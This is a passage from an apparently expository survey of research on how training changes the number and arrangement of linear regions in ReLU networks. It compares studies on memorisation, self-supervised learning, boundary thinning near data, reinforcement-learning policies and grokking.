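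Most of this growth was slow. With 500 points, the network had only 1,549 regions after 100 epochs. However, the length of training doesn't fully explain why the MNIST counts changed so little. Twenty epochs of MNIST in batches of 128 images take about 9,400 update steps. The 500-point network, trained in batches of 32, had taken that many steps by about epoch 590, and by then its count had doubled.

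The starting count of about 1,151 is a quarter of the 4,608 that Hanin and Rolnick found for the same architecture. The most likely reason is that Qi and Wei counted regions only near the data, which lie between −1 and 1 in both directions. In that case, some of the growth may come from boundaries moving into that area. The six starting counts differ by at most three regions, which suggests that all six runs began from the same random network. The table therefore shows little about how much the results would vary with a different starting network.

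The number of regions can grow without memorisation. Qi and Wei also trained networks for 100 epochs on two regular datasets of 1,000 points each, one with two interlocking half-moons and the other with five classes arranged in rings. The number of regions grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3 on the half-moons and about 2.1 on the rings. After 100 epochs, the network with layers of width 32 had 1,725 regions on the half-moons and 2,505 on the rings, but only 1,244 on 1,000 points with random labels. Random labels led to more regions only after much longer training.

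The collapse at 10,000 points may have happened because training failed to find a useful arrangement of regions. Qi and Wei instead attribute it to data too complex for the network to express. That is less likely because the network had not run out of regions. The same architecture had over 4,000 of them when it was trained on 500 points. If a network can't separate densely packed points with random labels, the best it can do is predict a probability of about one half everywhere, and a constant function needs only one region.

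A later paper by the same two researchers and others, *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), moves towards this explanation. The researchers count every region in a bounded area by starting in one region and crossing its walls into its neighbours until they find no new ones. In two or more dimensions, networks trained on harder tasks had markedly fewer regions, and in the hardest cases the networks also failed to form a useful boundary between the classes. The researchers emphasise that the architecture allows the same maximum number of regions in every case, and that training can settle on solutions that use only a small fraction of that number. They measure difficulty by the number of randomly labelled points, so the result may not carry over to complex tasks that have a learnable pattern.

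### Training without labels

Hanin and Rolnick, like Qi and Wei, trained classifiers on labelled examples. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, compared three methods that use labels with four self-supervised methods, which learn without labels. Self-supervised methods give a network two altered copies of the same image, for example one cropped and one blurred, and train it to produce similar outputs for both. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR and MoCo also make the outputs for different images less similar, while self-distillation methods such as SimSiam and BYOL don't.

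Muthivhi and van Zyl used the same main network for every method on a given dataset and trained it for 100 epochs. They counted the regions in a plane through three images from different classes. With SupCon, a contrastive method that uses labels, the count rose in the first ten epochs by 137% on MNIST and by 63% on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. From about epoch 20, the counts declined slowly for the methods that use labels.

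The number of regions in the self-supervised networks fell at first. On MNIST it levelled off at 47% (apparently of the initial count) for SimCLR and 62% for SimSiam and BYOL. The contrastive networks then gained regions steadily, while the self-distillation networks gained a few and slowly lost them. At the end of training on MNIST, an ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions in the plane, SupCon 11,349, SimCLR 4,297 and SimSiam 3,653.

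Muthivhi and van Zyl suggest that pulling together the outputs for two copies of an image makes the copies more likely to share an activation pattern, which merges regions, while pushing apart the outputs for different images splits regions. They tested an extreme case by removing the part of SimSiam that stops it from giving every image the same output. Within about 150 steps, only about 5% of the initial regions remained. The spread of the outputs, a more common warning sign of this failure, didn't start to decline steadily until about step 400.

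The comparison between methods is less controlled than the collapse experiment because the learning rates and batch sizes also differed. MoCo ended with 8,731 regions on MNIST, a higher count than one of the methods that use labels, but it trained on batches of 64 images instead of 256, so it took about four times as many steps per epoch. SupCon and SimCLR are easier to compare because they used the same learning rate and batch size on MNIST. SupCon still ended with more than twice as many regions as SimCLR. The training objective can therefore determine whether the number of regions rises or falls, even when the architecture and images are the same.

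### A count that fell on medical data

In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied the shapes of regions as well as their number. They measured a region's shape by counting its faces, the flat walls that enclose it. One of their networks predicted whether a COVID-19 patient was at high risk. Its five inputs were yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient smoked or had high blood pressure, and it had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each and one output.

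Over 400 epochs, the number of regions fell. Regions with fewer than eight faces became rarer and those with 10 to 13 became more common. At the end, none had more than 22 faces, although about 40 were possible. A large number of hyperplanes in general position in five dimensions form regions with about ten faces on average, so the regions did not become unusually complicated.

This result is weak evidence about training in general. Each input is five yes-or-no answers, so the 388,878 patient records contain at most 32 different inputs, and the network has little to learn. The learning rate, 0.1, was also a hundred times the rate Hanin and Rolnick normally used and ten times the rate at which their memorisation runs failed.

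Fan and colleagues also estimated the number of regions by sampling 8,000 points and recording which regions they fell in. One hidden layer of 40 neurons makes about 760,000 regions in five dimensions, and a random network with two layers of 20 should have a similar number. The 8,000 points can land in at most 8,000 of these regions, and they are more likely to land in large ones. The measured count would therefore drop if a few regions grew to fill most of the sampled space, even if the total stayed the same.

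In the same paper, a small MNIST network with hidden layers of 7, 7 and 6 neurons gained regions over 480 epochs. Fan and colleagues trained it with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 and counted the regions on a plane through one image. The two experiments used different data, learning rates and counting methods, so we can't tell from them which of these made one count fall and the other rise.

All these networks are small by current standards, but exact counting is spreading to other architectures. *AffineLens* (2026) presents a method for enumerating regions in convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, and residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. The experiments also track regions during training with ReLU and LeakyReLU, a variant that keeps a small slope when a neuron is off.

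### Whether theory keeps the count low

Hanin and Rolnick argue that their theorem gives reason to expect the low counts they observed. It limits the average number of regions per unit of volume in any random network that meets its conditions. If networks continue to meet those conditions during training, with roughly the same constants, the number of regions can't grow exponentially with depth.

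A theorem about random networks can also apply to trained ones, because a trained network depends on random initial weights and usually on the random order of the examples. Training adjusts the weights and biases together, so they are no longer independent, but the theorem doesn't require independence. This part of the argument holds as long as the trained parameters still have a continuous distribution, which Hanin and Rolnick consider reasonable to expect.

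The assumption that training keeps the constants small may not hold. One constant limits the neurons' gradients, and the other limits how tightly the biases cluster. Hanin and Rolnick write that there is "no a priori reason" for either to remain bounded during training. If the gradients doubled, the limit on the number of breakpoints per unit of length would double, and the corresponding limit on corners in a plane would quadruple.

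The condition on biases could fail even if each bias, on its own, had a wide spread of possible values, because the condition depends on how precisely the other parameters determine each bias. In a sawtooth network, for example, each bias must be at a level that every stretch of the incoming zigzag crosses. If training coordinated weights and biases this closely, the weights would almost determine the biases, and the theorem would allow a very large number of regions. The paper on complexity lists the effect of training on gradients and biases as future work.

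The assumption is most plausible for extremely wide networks. In the kernel regime, each weight moves so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. Hanin and Rolnick believe that the gradients stay bounded in this case, although they haven't checked every detail of a proof. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that networks in this regime hardly change their regions during training. But most networks in the counting experiments have between 16 and 64 neurons per layer, so results about extremely wide networks may not apply to them.

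Even if the assumption holds, the theorem gives only an upper limit. It would explain why the number of regions doesn't become extremely large, but not why it stays close to its starting value on MNIST. It would also allow a fall from 1,152 regions to 35. The limit applies to bounded volumes, whereas the counts in infinite planes are totals. Hanin and Rolnick have only a heuristic argument for those. The experiments are therefore the main evidence that trained networks have few regions, and the theorem makes that result less surprising.

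### Longer curves without more regions

Raghu and colleagues found that weights can grow during training. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, without batch normalisation (a technique that rescales the signals inside a network). They fed the network a circular path that ran through two of the images and measured the length of the resulting curve after each layer. At initialisation, the length didn't grow exponentially with depth. During training, the curve became longer and its length began to grow exponentially from layer to layer, except where the network pooled neighbouring values or reduced the number of neurons. The scale of the weights increased in every layer. Curve length also increased in a network trained on MNIST.

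Raghu and colleagues measure what a network can express by trajectory length, which they link to the number of transitions. But they use hard-tanh networks both to prove that link and in the experiment where transitions rise in proportion to length. Hard-tanh neurons switch at fixed values, so a signal that swings over a wider range is more likely to cross them. In a ReLU network, the signals and thresholds can all grow together, so length can increase without adding transitions.

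Suppose training made every weight in an eight-layer ReLU network 20% larger and multiplied the biases of layer k by 1.2^k. By the scaling argument from the last section, every neuron would still switch at the same inputs. The output curve would be 1.2^8, or about 4.3, times as long but have the same number of pieces.

If the weights grow and the biases don't, the boundaries move towards the origin, as they do when the initial weights are larger. This would increase the number of regions counted near the origin but probably leave the total number about the same.

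Besides scaling the weights, training changes their directions and the relations between neurons, and these changes could add regions while the curve grows longer. The scaling argument therefore shows only that a curve can grow longer without the number of regions increasing. Neither Raghu and colleagues nor Hanin and Rolnick tracked both quantities in the same ReLU network, so their results don't show how closely length and region count change together in practice.

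*Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) compares how much the weights and the activation patterns change during training, and finds some evidence that the patterns tend to settle first while the weights continue to change. This is possible because, for almost every input, a small enough change in the parameters does not change the activation pattern. The comparison includes transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but only their ReLU layers. Patterns at particular inputs are not a count of regions, but if they settle while the weights are still changing, the size of the weights is a poor guide to how the regions are changing.

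### Forcing a network to keep more regions

A function with 1,000 straight pieces needs surprisingly few neurons in principle. Qi and colleagues give a bound for ReLU networks along a line:

number of pieces ≤ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) … (n_L + 1)

where n₁ to n_L are the widths of the L hidden layers. This bound allows three layers of nine neurons, 27 in all, to make 1,000 pieces. At the usual rate of about one region per neuron, a network would need about 1,000 neurons. For three layers of 32 the bound is 35,937 pieces, and an ordinary network has about 97.

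Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2025), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, tried to make use of this unused capacity. They restrict the weights so that a network with d hidden layers has exactly 2^d regions on the interval from 0 to 1, and they keep the restriction in force while the network learns. Each layer computes a tent, as in the folding construction from the last section, but the peak can be anywhere between 0 and 1. For a peak at a, the tent is

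T(x) = (1/a)·ReLU(x) − (1/(a − a²))·ReLU(x − a)

With a = 0.5, this is the symmetric tent from before. Moving the peaks can't destroy any pieces, because every stretch of the zigzag still runs all the way between 0 and 1, so each layer still doubles the number of pieces.

Training adjusts the positions of the peaks instead of the individual weights. In each step, the program calculates the weights from the peaks, measures the error, and works out how moving each peak would change the error. Because the weights always come from the peaks, training can't make the kind of change that ruined the sawtooth network when Hanin and Rolnick added noise to it.

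A zigzag with 32 teeth is rarely a useful output, so each layer has two further neurons besides the two that make the tent. One adds up the zigzags from successive layers, and the other supplies the biases. If the height of each zigzag shrinks in the right proportion, the sum approaches a smooth curve as layers are added. Writing aᵢ for the peak position in layer i and sᵢ for the height of its zigzag, Milkert and colleagues prove that the slope of the limiting curve can be continuous only if

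sᵢ₊₁ = sᵢ(1 − aᵢ₊₁)aᵢ₊₂

When every peak is at 0.5, each zigzag is a quarter as high as the one before, and subtracting the zigzags from a straight line gives the parabola x². Different peak positions give other curves that bend in only one direction.

Milkert and colleagues call this first phase pretraining. They then lift the restriction and train all the weights in the usual way. The network can now lose regions, but they argue that small changes will preserve them if pretraining has already brought the network close to a good solution.

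Tests of the method used simple curves, networks with five hidden layers of four neurons, and 30 runs for each approach. The restriction gives such a network 32 regions. On x³, the best network with ordinary random initial weights had a mean squared error of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. Starting with 32 regions but training normally from the beginning reduced the best error to 7.6 × 10⁻⁷, and holding the regions in place during pretraining reduced it to 7.9 × 10⁻⁸. The average errors differed even more, but about half of the ordinary networks failed completely because too many of their neurons were off, so the best runs give a fairer comparison.

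The improvement is too large for the number of regions alone to explain. Twenty neurons with one breakpoint each would make about 21 regions, not many fewer than 32. By a standard approximation, the smallest possible error when fitting x³ with n straight pieces is about 0.009/n⁴. Five well-placed pieces would roughly match the error of the best ordinary network, and about 19 would match that of the best pretrained network. An ordinary network of this size could have 19 pieces, but its random breakpoints may lie outside the interval or in places where they help little. The restriction puts all 32 regions inside the interval and arranges them in a pattern suited to smooth curves.

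The extra regions didn't lead to overfitting in these tests. When Milkert and colleagues trained on only ten points of x³, far fewer than the 32 regions, the best error on ten unseen points fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ with ordinary training to 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ with pretraining. The method also helped on a function of two inputs when they combined two of the restricted networks. However, all the targets were smooth, which suits a method designed to produce smooth functions.

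The experiments show that much better solutions exist within the same architecture and that ordinary training doesn't find them. Milkert and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent, which has no direct way to increase the number of regions. The count is a whole number, and a tiny change in the weights almost never alters it, so it has no useful gradient. In one ordinary network they plot, the first two layers add no regions on the interval because none of their neurons switches there, and no tiny adjustment would make one switch.

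The four-neuron example from the first section shows how a network can fail to add useful boundaries. With its bias at 0.35, the second-layer neuron stays off around x = 0.5, where its pre-activation peaks at 0.3. Lowering the bias below 0.3 would add two boundaries. But a ReLU neuron that is off for an input receives no gradient from that input, so training examples near 0.5 can't lower its bias, even if the extra boundaries would reduce the error there. New boundaries could appear only as a side effect, either because examples elsewhere that turn the neuron on lower its bias or because changes in the first layer raise the peak.

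The advantage was much smaller in image classification. Milkert and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of the image classifier VGG-16 with layers built from their restricted networks, then retrained them on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The new version was ahead early in training, but the two finished with comparable accuracy. Lifting the restriction partway through training had been critical on the simple curves, but it seemed to make no difference here. They conclude that classification may not need very precise boundaries between classes, and expect the method to be more useful for large problems that require accurate numerical predictions.

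## Whether regions thin out around the training data

Training can move a network's regions without changing how many there are. In the three-neuron example from the first section, suppose training moves the boundaries from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. There are still four regions between 0 and 1, but the boundary nearest to an input at 0.3 is now 0.4 away instead of 0.1.

Two early studies of MNIST networks seem to conflict on whether boundaries move away from the training data. Novak and colleagues found fewer boundaries near training images than elsewhere. Hanin and Rolnick found that boundaries were about equally close to training images, test images and random points. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) describes the findings as inconsistent.

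### Ellipses through training images

Novak and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 20 layers of 200 neurons on MNIST 128 times and averaged the results. The trained networks classified every training image correctly. The researchers then counted transitions along three kinds of closed path:

- a random ellipse around the origin, which is extremely unlikely to pass near a real image
- an ellipse through three training images of different digits
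- an ellipse through three training images of the same digit

Between the images, the path passes through blends of them. Blends of three 4s look more like real digits than blends of a 4, a 7 and a 0, so the same-digit ellipse should stay closer to realistic images.

Transition density was uniform along the random ellipses. On the ellipses through training images, it fell near each of the three images and rose again between them. It was also lower between images of the same digit than between images of different digits.

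These measurements compare places within trained networks, so they don't directly show what training changed. A formula for random networks provides the missing baseline. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, consider one neuron with Gaussian weights and bias and take the earlier layers as given. As the input moves along a straight path,

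expected switches of the neuron = (1/π) · ∫ √(Q/S − (C/S)²) dt

Here t is the position along the path, S is the variance of the pre-activation minus the bias, Q is the variance of its slope, and C is the covariance of the two. As the layers become wide and the biases shrink to zero, the square root approaches the angle the path sweeps around the origin per unit of t. On average, each neuron then switches once every 180 degrees, so a full circle around the origin should cross about 8,000 boundaries in an untrained network with 4,000 neurons.

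Novak and colleagues used networks without biases and rescaled every image to the same distance from the origin. An ellipse through three images that are about equally far apart therefore stays at a nearly constant distance from the origin, and a point moving along it turns around the origin at a nearly constant rate. Before training, the transition density along the ellipse should be almost uniform, so the dips near the images must come from training.

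The difference between same-digit and different-digit ellipses is harder to interpret. Images of the same digit are usually closer together, so an ellipse through them is shorter and would cross fewer boundaries even in an untrained network.

Novak and colleagues also plotted boundaries in a plane through three training images, before and after training. After training, the boundaries ran much more in some directions than in others, and few passed near the three images. However, the plot shows only the boundaries from the last hidden layer of a different network, which had 15 layers of 300 neurons. That network used ReLU6, a version of ReLU that caps the output at 6, so each neuron switches at two values instead of one.

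They trained this network on copies of the images that were shifted by up to four pixels, flipped, or rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. This trains the network to give the same answer for every copy, which might by itself remove boundaries near an image. The ellipses are better evidence about ordinary ReLU training.

### Distances from random, training and test points

Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance from each of 10,000 random points to the nearest boundary, using the formula from the first section, and averaged over 12 training runs. Throughout training, the average distance stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. They repeated the measurement from training and test images and reported similar results, but they give no separate figures for the images, so a modest difference is possible.

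They also plotted the full distribution of distances for one network of depth 4 and width 16. Over 20 epochs, it shifted slightly towards larger distances but otherwise changed little, which they describe as agreeing with Novak and colleagues. The agreement is loose, because these distances are measured from random points, and Novak and colleagues found thinning near training images but a uniform density on random ellipses.

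Their plot of a plane through images of a 0, a 1 and a 2 differs from earlier plots, and they suggest this may be partly because they used ReLU instead of ReLU6. The caption attributes the earlier plots to another paper, apparently by mistake, since the text says the experiment follows Novak and colleagues.

### Why the two results differ

Both results could be correct if training mainly removes the boundaries that lie between one image and another. Suppose the only boundaries in a plane are horizontal lines 0.1 apart. Every point is within 0.05 of a boundary, but a horizontal path between two of the lines crosses none. Boundaries would therefore seem absent if we counted crossings along that path, but dense if we measured the distance to the nearest one.

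In a network, the number of transitions depends on how fast each pre-activation changes along the chosen path, while the distance to the nearest boundary depends on how fast it changes in its steepest direction. Real images may never vary in that direction. MNIST inputs have 784 dimensions, so there are many such directions. The strongly directional boundaries in Novak and colleagues' picture fit this explanation. Counting transitions from each training image, both towards other images and in random directions, would test this explanation, but neither paper reports this comparison.

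The choice of random points may also matter. Hanin and Rolnick drew each pixel from a normal distribution with that pixel's mean and variance in the MNIST training images. Their random points therefore resemble the average digit with noise added, and pixels that are black in every image stay black. Novak and colleagues built their random ellipses from noise alone, with a mean of zero in every pixel. If training thins out boundaries in a broad area around the digits, Hanin and Rolnick's random points may lie inside it. That would also explain why the distances from random points shifted slightly upwards.

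A difference in the points' distance from the origin is a less likely explanation, because matching the mean and variance of every pixel also matches the average squared distance from the origin. Such a difference would matter when biases are close to zero, because the distance to the nearest boundary then grows in proportion to the distance from the origin, and dim images would tend to have closer boundaries than bright ones.

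Hanin and Rolnick initialized their networks' biases so close to zero that a typical first-layer boundary started less than 0.001 units from the origin. An MNIST image is about 9 units from the origin if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At that distance, the regions look almost like the cones of a network without biases.

Biases could matter more as training changes them. In a network without biases, training can rotate the first-layer boundaries but can't move them off the origin. Clearing these boundaries from the space around an image therefore requires clearing them from the whole ray that runs from the origin through the image, which includes every dimmer and brighter copy of it. With biases, training could clear a smaller area.

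The networks also differed in depth and in how fully they fitted the data. Hanin and Rolnick's networks had only a few layers and reached 95 to 98% test accuracy within 20 epochs, while Novak and colleagues trained 20-layer networks to 100% training accuracy. Training length alone might explain some of the disagreement, since *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* cites evidence that the number of regions near the data drops late in training. Neither study varied these factors one at a time or used both measurements on the same network, so the cause is still unknown.

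### Within and between classes

Özkan and Hirsch measured where training adds and removes boundaries, using the Breast Cancer Wisconsin records, which describe cells from benign and malignant tumours. They counted switches along straight segments between held-out records. Their formula predicted the counts accurately before training. After training, the counts had fallen on segments between records of the same class and risen on segments between records of different classes.

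This result supports Novak and colleagues' finding for same-digit and different-digit ellipses, and the comparison with an untrained network removes the problem of path length. An average over all directions could miss the change, because a fall within classes can offset a rise between them. This arrangement of boundaries makes sense for a classifier, because the correct answer changes only between classes, so that is where the function needs to bend.

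Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, bounded the number of linear regions in small balls around individual points. They trained networks with two or three hidden layers to tell 0s from 4s in MNIST images shrunk to 6 by 6 pixels. For a ball of radius 0.4 around each point, their algorithm identifies the neurons that might switch on or off inside it. If there are C such neurons, the ball meets at most 2^C regions. They calculated this bound for 1,000 points of each of four kinds: training images, test images, random images within each pixel's range in the training data, and random images that use the full range of grey.

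The number of training images with only one region in the ball around them almost always grew during training, so boundaries tended to move away from the images. Balls around training images still tended to contain more regions than balls around arbitrary points. These findings are compatible because an area can lose boundaries and still have more than its surroundings.

The comparison with random images has two weaknesses. Handwritten digits are mostly black, so an image of random greys is much brighter and lies further from the origin. If the biases are small, a ball of fixed size will meet fewer boundaries there even in an untrained network. The numbers are also upper bounds that add up worst cases from layer to layer, so they may exaggerate differences between places in input space.

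Even where regions thin out around an image, some of its neighbours can lie in other regions. Joyce and Verschelde trained networks for five epochs and checked how many of the 10,000 MNIST test images fell into the same region as at least one of the 60,000 training images. On average, 9,349 did in networks with three layers of 16 neurons, but only 3,201 did in networks with three layers of 32. On greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the larger network had only about seven such test images. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) reports that even simple MNIST networks place fewer than 1% of images in a shared region. Two images of the same digit can therefore have relatively few boundaries between them but still almost always have at least one.

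### Paths that a policy follows

For images, researchers have to choose a path between data points, whereas reinforcement learning provides one. A network called a policy controls an agent, such as a simulated robot, and learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its input describes the current state, such as the positions and speeds of the robot's joints, and each attempt at the task traces a path through the space of states.

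Cohan and colleagues reasoned that a policy might develop more regions in the areas it visits often, because smaller regions allow finer control. They tested this on four simulated robots, mainly HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that learns to run. They trained 18 policy architectures with 32 to 192 neurons in one to four hidden layers, five times each, using a standard method called PPO. For each path they counted transitions exactly, joining successive states with straight lines, and calculated

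region density = transitions / (number of neurons × path length)

Cohan and colleagues recorded paths from the fully trained policy, then measured the density of region boundaries along those same paths at earlier stages of training. On HalfCheetah, the density rose gradually by about 50%, and every architecture showed the same pattern. The policy gained boundaries where it would eventually operate, but Cohan and colleagues consider the increase too small to be the main source of its complexity.

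The density of transitions fell along the paths that the policy was following at each stage of training. Early in training the robot barely moves, so its path is short and crosses few boundaries. Both the length and the number of transitions then grow, but the length grows faster. For example, if a path grows from 1 unit with 20 transitions to 10 units with 100, the density halves from 20 transitions per unit to 10. The density can therefore fall without the network losing boundaries along any particular path.

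The boundaries also did not concentrate strongly around the learned behaviour. Their density fell very slightly along paths produced by random actions and stayed in the same range as on the final policy's paths. The number of transitions between regions along infinite lines through the origin stayed at about one per neuron, as Hanin and Rolnick had found for MNIST.

The density on fixed paths also rose in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task without the repetitive motion of running, but the density on the current policy's paths didn't fall. With another training method, SAC, the density started high and dropped quickly before rising again.

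Cohan and colleagues also used supervised learning, as in image classification, to train networks to imitate the finished HalfCheetah policies from recorded examples. These networks showed no general rise in density. They were trained on the whole range of states from the beginning, whereas a policy trained by trial and error reaches new states as it improves. Their initial weights and biases also came from a different distribution, so the experiment doesn't show which difference matters.

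Cohan and colleagues have one result that looks more like Novak and colleagues' findings. When they plotted planes through three states from a HalfCheetah path, they were surprised to find that the states lay in areas with fewer boundaries. But states from random-action paths did too.

Geometry may explain part of this pattern, because the middle of a triangle is usually closer to the origin than its corners, and boundaries are denser near the origin when biases are small. For three inputs at right angles to one another and equally far from the origin, the formula for random networks with no biases gives a boundary density 1.7 to 3 times as high at the centre of the triangle as at its corners, depending on the direction in which boundaries are counted. Cohan and colleagues' networks started with all biases at zero, so the three states would appear to lie in sparse areas even without training.

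The concentration of regions near the origin can persist in trained networks. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) plots the regions of a network with two inputs after it learned a wave-shaped function, and the smallest and most densely packed regions lie close to the origin. Showing that training thinned out the regions around the data therefore requires pictures of both a trained and an untrained network, as in Novak and colleagues' plot.

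### Regions in two dimensions

When a network has only two inputs, researchers can draw the whole arrangement of linear regions and compare it with the task. Sattelberg and colleagues animated networks learning to separate points in a disc from points in a ring around it. To do this, a network has to enclose the disc, which requires at least three neurons in some layer because it takes at least three straight lines to enclose an area.

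The smallest network had a single layer of three neurons. A single layer has a fixed number of regions, here seven, so this network could learn only by moving its boundaries and changing the function's slope within each region. In larger networks, with three layers of eight neurons, the first layers set up most of the structure and many of the deeper layers modified it only slightly. A boundary in a later layer can bend only where it crosses a boundary from an earlier layer, so the positions of the first boundaries constrain all the others.

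Qi and Wei also plotted their networks learning the half-moon data from the last section, and found that training kept refining the boundary between the classes.

Joyce and Verschelde drew every region of networks trained to reproduce a function of two inputs. The networks had two or five hidden layers of five neurons each and were trained on an even grid of points. One target was sin(r)/r, where r is the distance from the origin. Its graph looks like circular ripples. The regions of the five-layer network formed a pattern that resembled the ripples, and those of the two-layer network showed the pattern in less detail.

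Another target had a regular arrangement of peaks and valleys. In the five-layer network, boundaries from the early layers formed long lines around them, and later layers added smaller radial patterns. Nine such patterns appeared, although no layer had more than five neurons. Joyce and Verschelde attribute this to folding, as in the tent example, which makes one boundary from a later layer appear in several places. Training can therefore produce some of the reuse that random networks lack, even if it doesn't produce an exponential number of regions.

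Joyce and Verschelde chose their last target function, sin(tan(x/2)) · sin(tan(y/2)), to induce overfitting, in which a network fits accidental details of its training data. The function oscillates faster and faster as x or y approaches π. The trained networks had clusters of tiny regions near the centre and very uneven regions near the edges. They interpret the clusters as a sign of overfitting, but the networks were probably too small to fit their data that closely. The larger one has 141 weights and biases, while the grid contains about 40,000 points and no noise. The clusters more likely formed because the function changes too quickly for a small network to fit.

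The grid covered the square evenly, so differences in the amount of nearby data can't explain where the small regions formed. The shape of the target function is a better explanation, since a network needs more boundaries where the function's slope changes often. By the same reasoning, regions in a classification task should thin out around the training data when the data form compact classes, and thin out little or not at all when the answer changes from one training point to the next.

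## When regions grow and shrink in the course of training

Comparing a network only before and after training misses what happens in between. For example, boundaries could gather around the training images early on and move away later. Researchers who tracked the regions throughout training found reversals, but they used different measures and trained their networks for very different lengths of time.

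### The first 20 epochs

In Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST experiments, the average distance from a random point to the nearest boundary rose quickly at the start of training and then fell more slowly. It stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons, which is 0.002 to 0.008 for 192 neurons. The regions in a plane through three training images also expanded and then contracted. The number of regions along lines dipped and rebounded over the same period, as expected, because fewer boundaries leave more room between them.

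Hanin and Rolnick also plotted the distance against test accuracy instead of time, and the curve suggested two phases of learning. They connected these with a finding by Arpit and colleagues (2017) that networks learn general patterns before memorising individual examples. On this account, regions expand while the network learns patterns that many images share, then contract as it fits smaller regions to single images. Hanin and Rolnick call this "speculation" and say it needs more experiments and theory.

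Their own measurements give one reason to doubt that memorising single images caused the contraction. The results were similar for training images, test images and random points, and a network has nothing to memorise at a random point. If memorisation were the cause, boundaries should have closed in on training images more than on other points.

Zhu and colleagues found the same sequence in their upper bound on the number of regions in a small ball around each point. They trained with SGD instead of Adam, used two learning rates, repeated each experiment ten times and calculated the bound every two epochs for 20 epochs. The average bound fell for the first several epochs and then rose around training, test and random images. The average distance to the nearest boundary rose and then fell. Both trends were clearer around real images than around random ones, which suggests some connection with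 the data. But they also appeared around test images, and distinguishing 0s from 4s requires little memorisation.

The bound rose later in training even though the number of training images with only one region in their ball almost always kept growing. The rise may come from a minority of points, because the bound for each point is 2^C, where C is the number of neurons that might switch, and this grows very quickly with C. If 999 points have C = 0 and one has C = 20, the average bound is about 1,050.

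### Local complexity over thousands of epochs

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, trained networks for much longer. Their measure of local complexity is the number of neurons that switch within a small neighbourhood of a data point. They calculate it in three steps:

1. Choose random directions at right angles to one another, usually 25, and move a small distance r both ways along each. This gives 50 corners around the data point. The usual r is 0.005.
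2. Feed the corners into the first layer and count the neurons that are on at some corners and off at others.
3. Pass the corners' outputs to the next layer, count again, and add up the counts from all layers.

The first-layer count is exact because a flat boundary that cuts the neighbourhood must separate some of its corners. In later layers the neighbourhood may have folded, and checking only the corners can miss the fold, just as sampling points on a path can miss switches between them. A small r reduces this error. As a check, Humayun and colleagues counted regions exactly around 500 training images at 20 stages of training, and the exact count and the corner-based count changed in similar ways.

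The neighbourhood is in effect even smaller than the radius r. MNIST images have 784 dimensions, so 25 random directions barely overlap with the direction in which a given neuron changes fastest. A first-layer boundary is typically counted only if it passes within about 0.0004 of the image. Local complexity therefore describes a point's immediate surroundings, as the distance to the nearest boundary does.

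In their main MNIST experiment, Humayun and colleagues trained a four-layer network of width 200 on only 1,000 images for 100,000 steps, or 20,000 epochs with batches of 200. Local complexity around the data fell, rose, and then fell again from about step 10,000 (epoch 2,000). They saw the same three phases in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The rise generally continued until the network fitted its training data almost perfectly.

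Humayun and two co-authors first described this sequence in *Training Dynamics of Deep Network Linear Regions* (2023). *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) instead groups it into two phases, with curve fitting until the training error reaches zero and then falling complexity near the training data.

During the final fall, local complexity also dropped around random points, so the region boundaries weren't simply spreading into the empty space between images. Humayun and colleagues computed every region in square slices of the input space and found that the boundaries had gathered along the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. Late in one run, two squares near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two squares of the same area further away contained 33,273 and 32,018. Humayun and colleagues call this region migration.

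### The link to grokking

In grokking, a network improves long after it has fitted its training data. Researchers first saw this in small transformers learning modular arithmetic, whose test accuracy stayed low for a long time and then rose. Humayun and colleagues produced it on MNIST by making the initial weights and biases eight times larger, which also removed the first fall in local complexity. In the 2023 experiments with enlarged weights, local complexity also rose a second time, just before test accuracy improved.

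With ordinary initial weights, test accuracy improves early, so Humayun and colleagues looked instead at accuracy on adversarial examples, which are test images with small changes chosen to make the network answer wrongly. A residual network trained on CIFAR-10 began to improve on these only after about 10,000 steps. By 200,000 steps it classified them almost as accurately as unaltered images. The researchers call this delayed robustness and also found it in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. The final fall in local complexity always began before the improvement. Despite the paper's title, the effect isn't universal, since batch normalisation prevented or greatly delayed it.

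Humayun and colleagues conclude that region migration causes grokking. Once the boundaries have moved away from the training images, the network is linear in a large area around each image, and the crowded boundaries further off let its output change sharply there. But a large region doesn't guarantee robustness, because the slope inside it also matters. Suppose the correct class's score leads by 1 and that lead can shrink by 10 per unit of distance. A change of size 0.1 is then enough to change the predicted class, even if the nearest boundary is much further away.

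Local complexity is also usually measured at a much smaller scale than that of an attack. An attack that changes each of 784 pixels by up to 0.03 can move an image by 0.84, about 170 times the usual r of 0.005. Humayun and colleagues report similar curves for larger neighbourhoods, which partly addresses this gap, but local complexity at the usual r gives little direct information about the area that an attack can reach.

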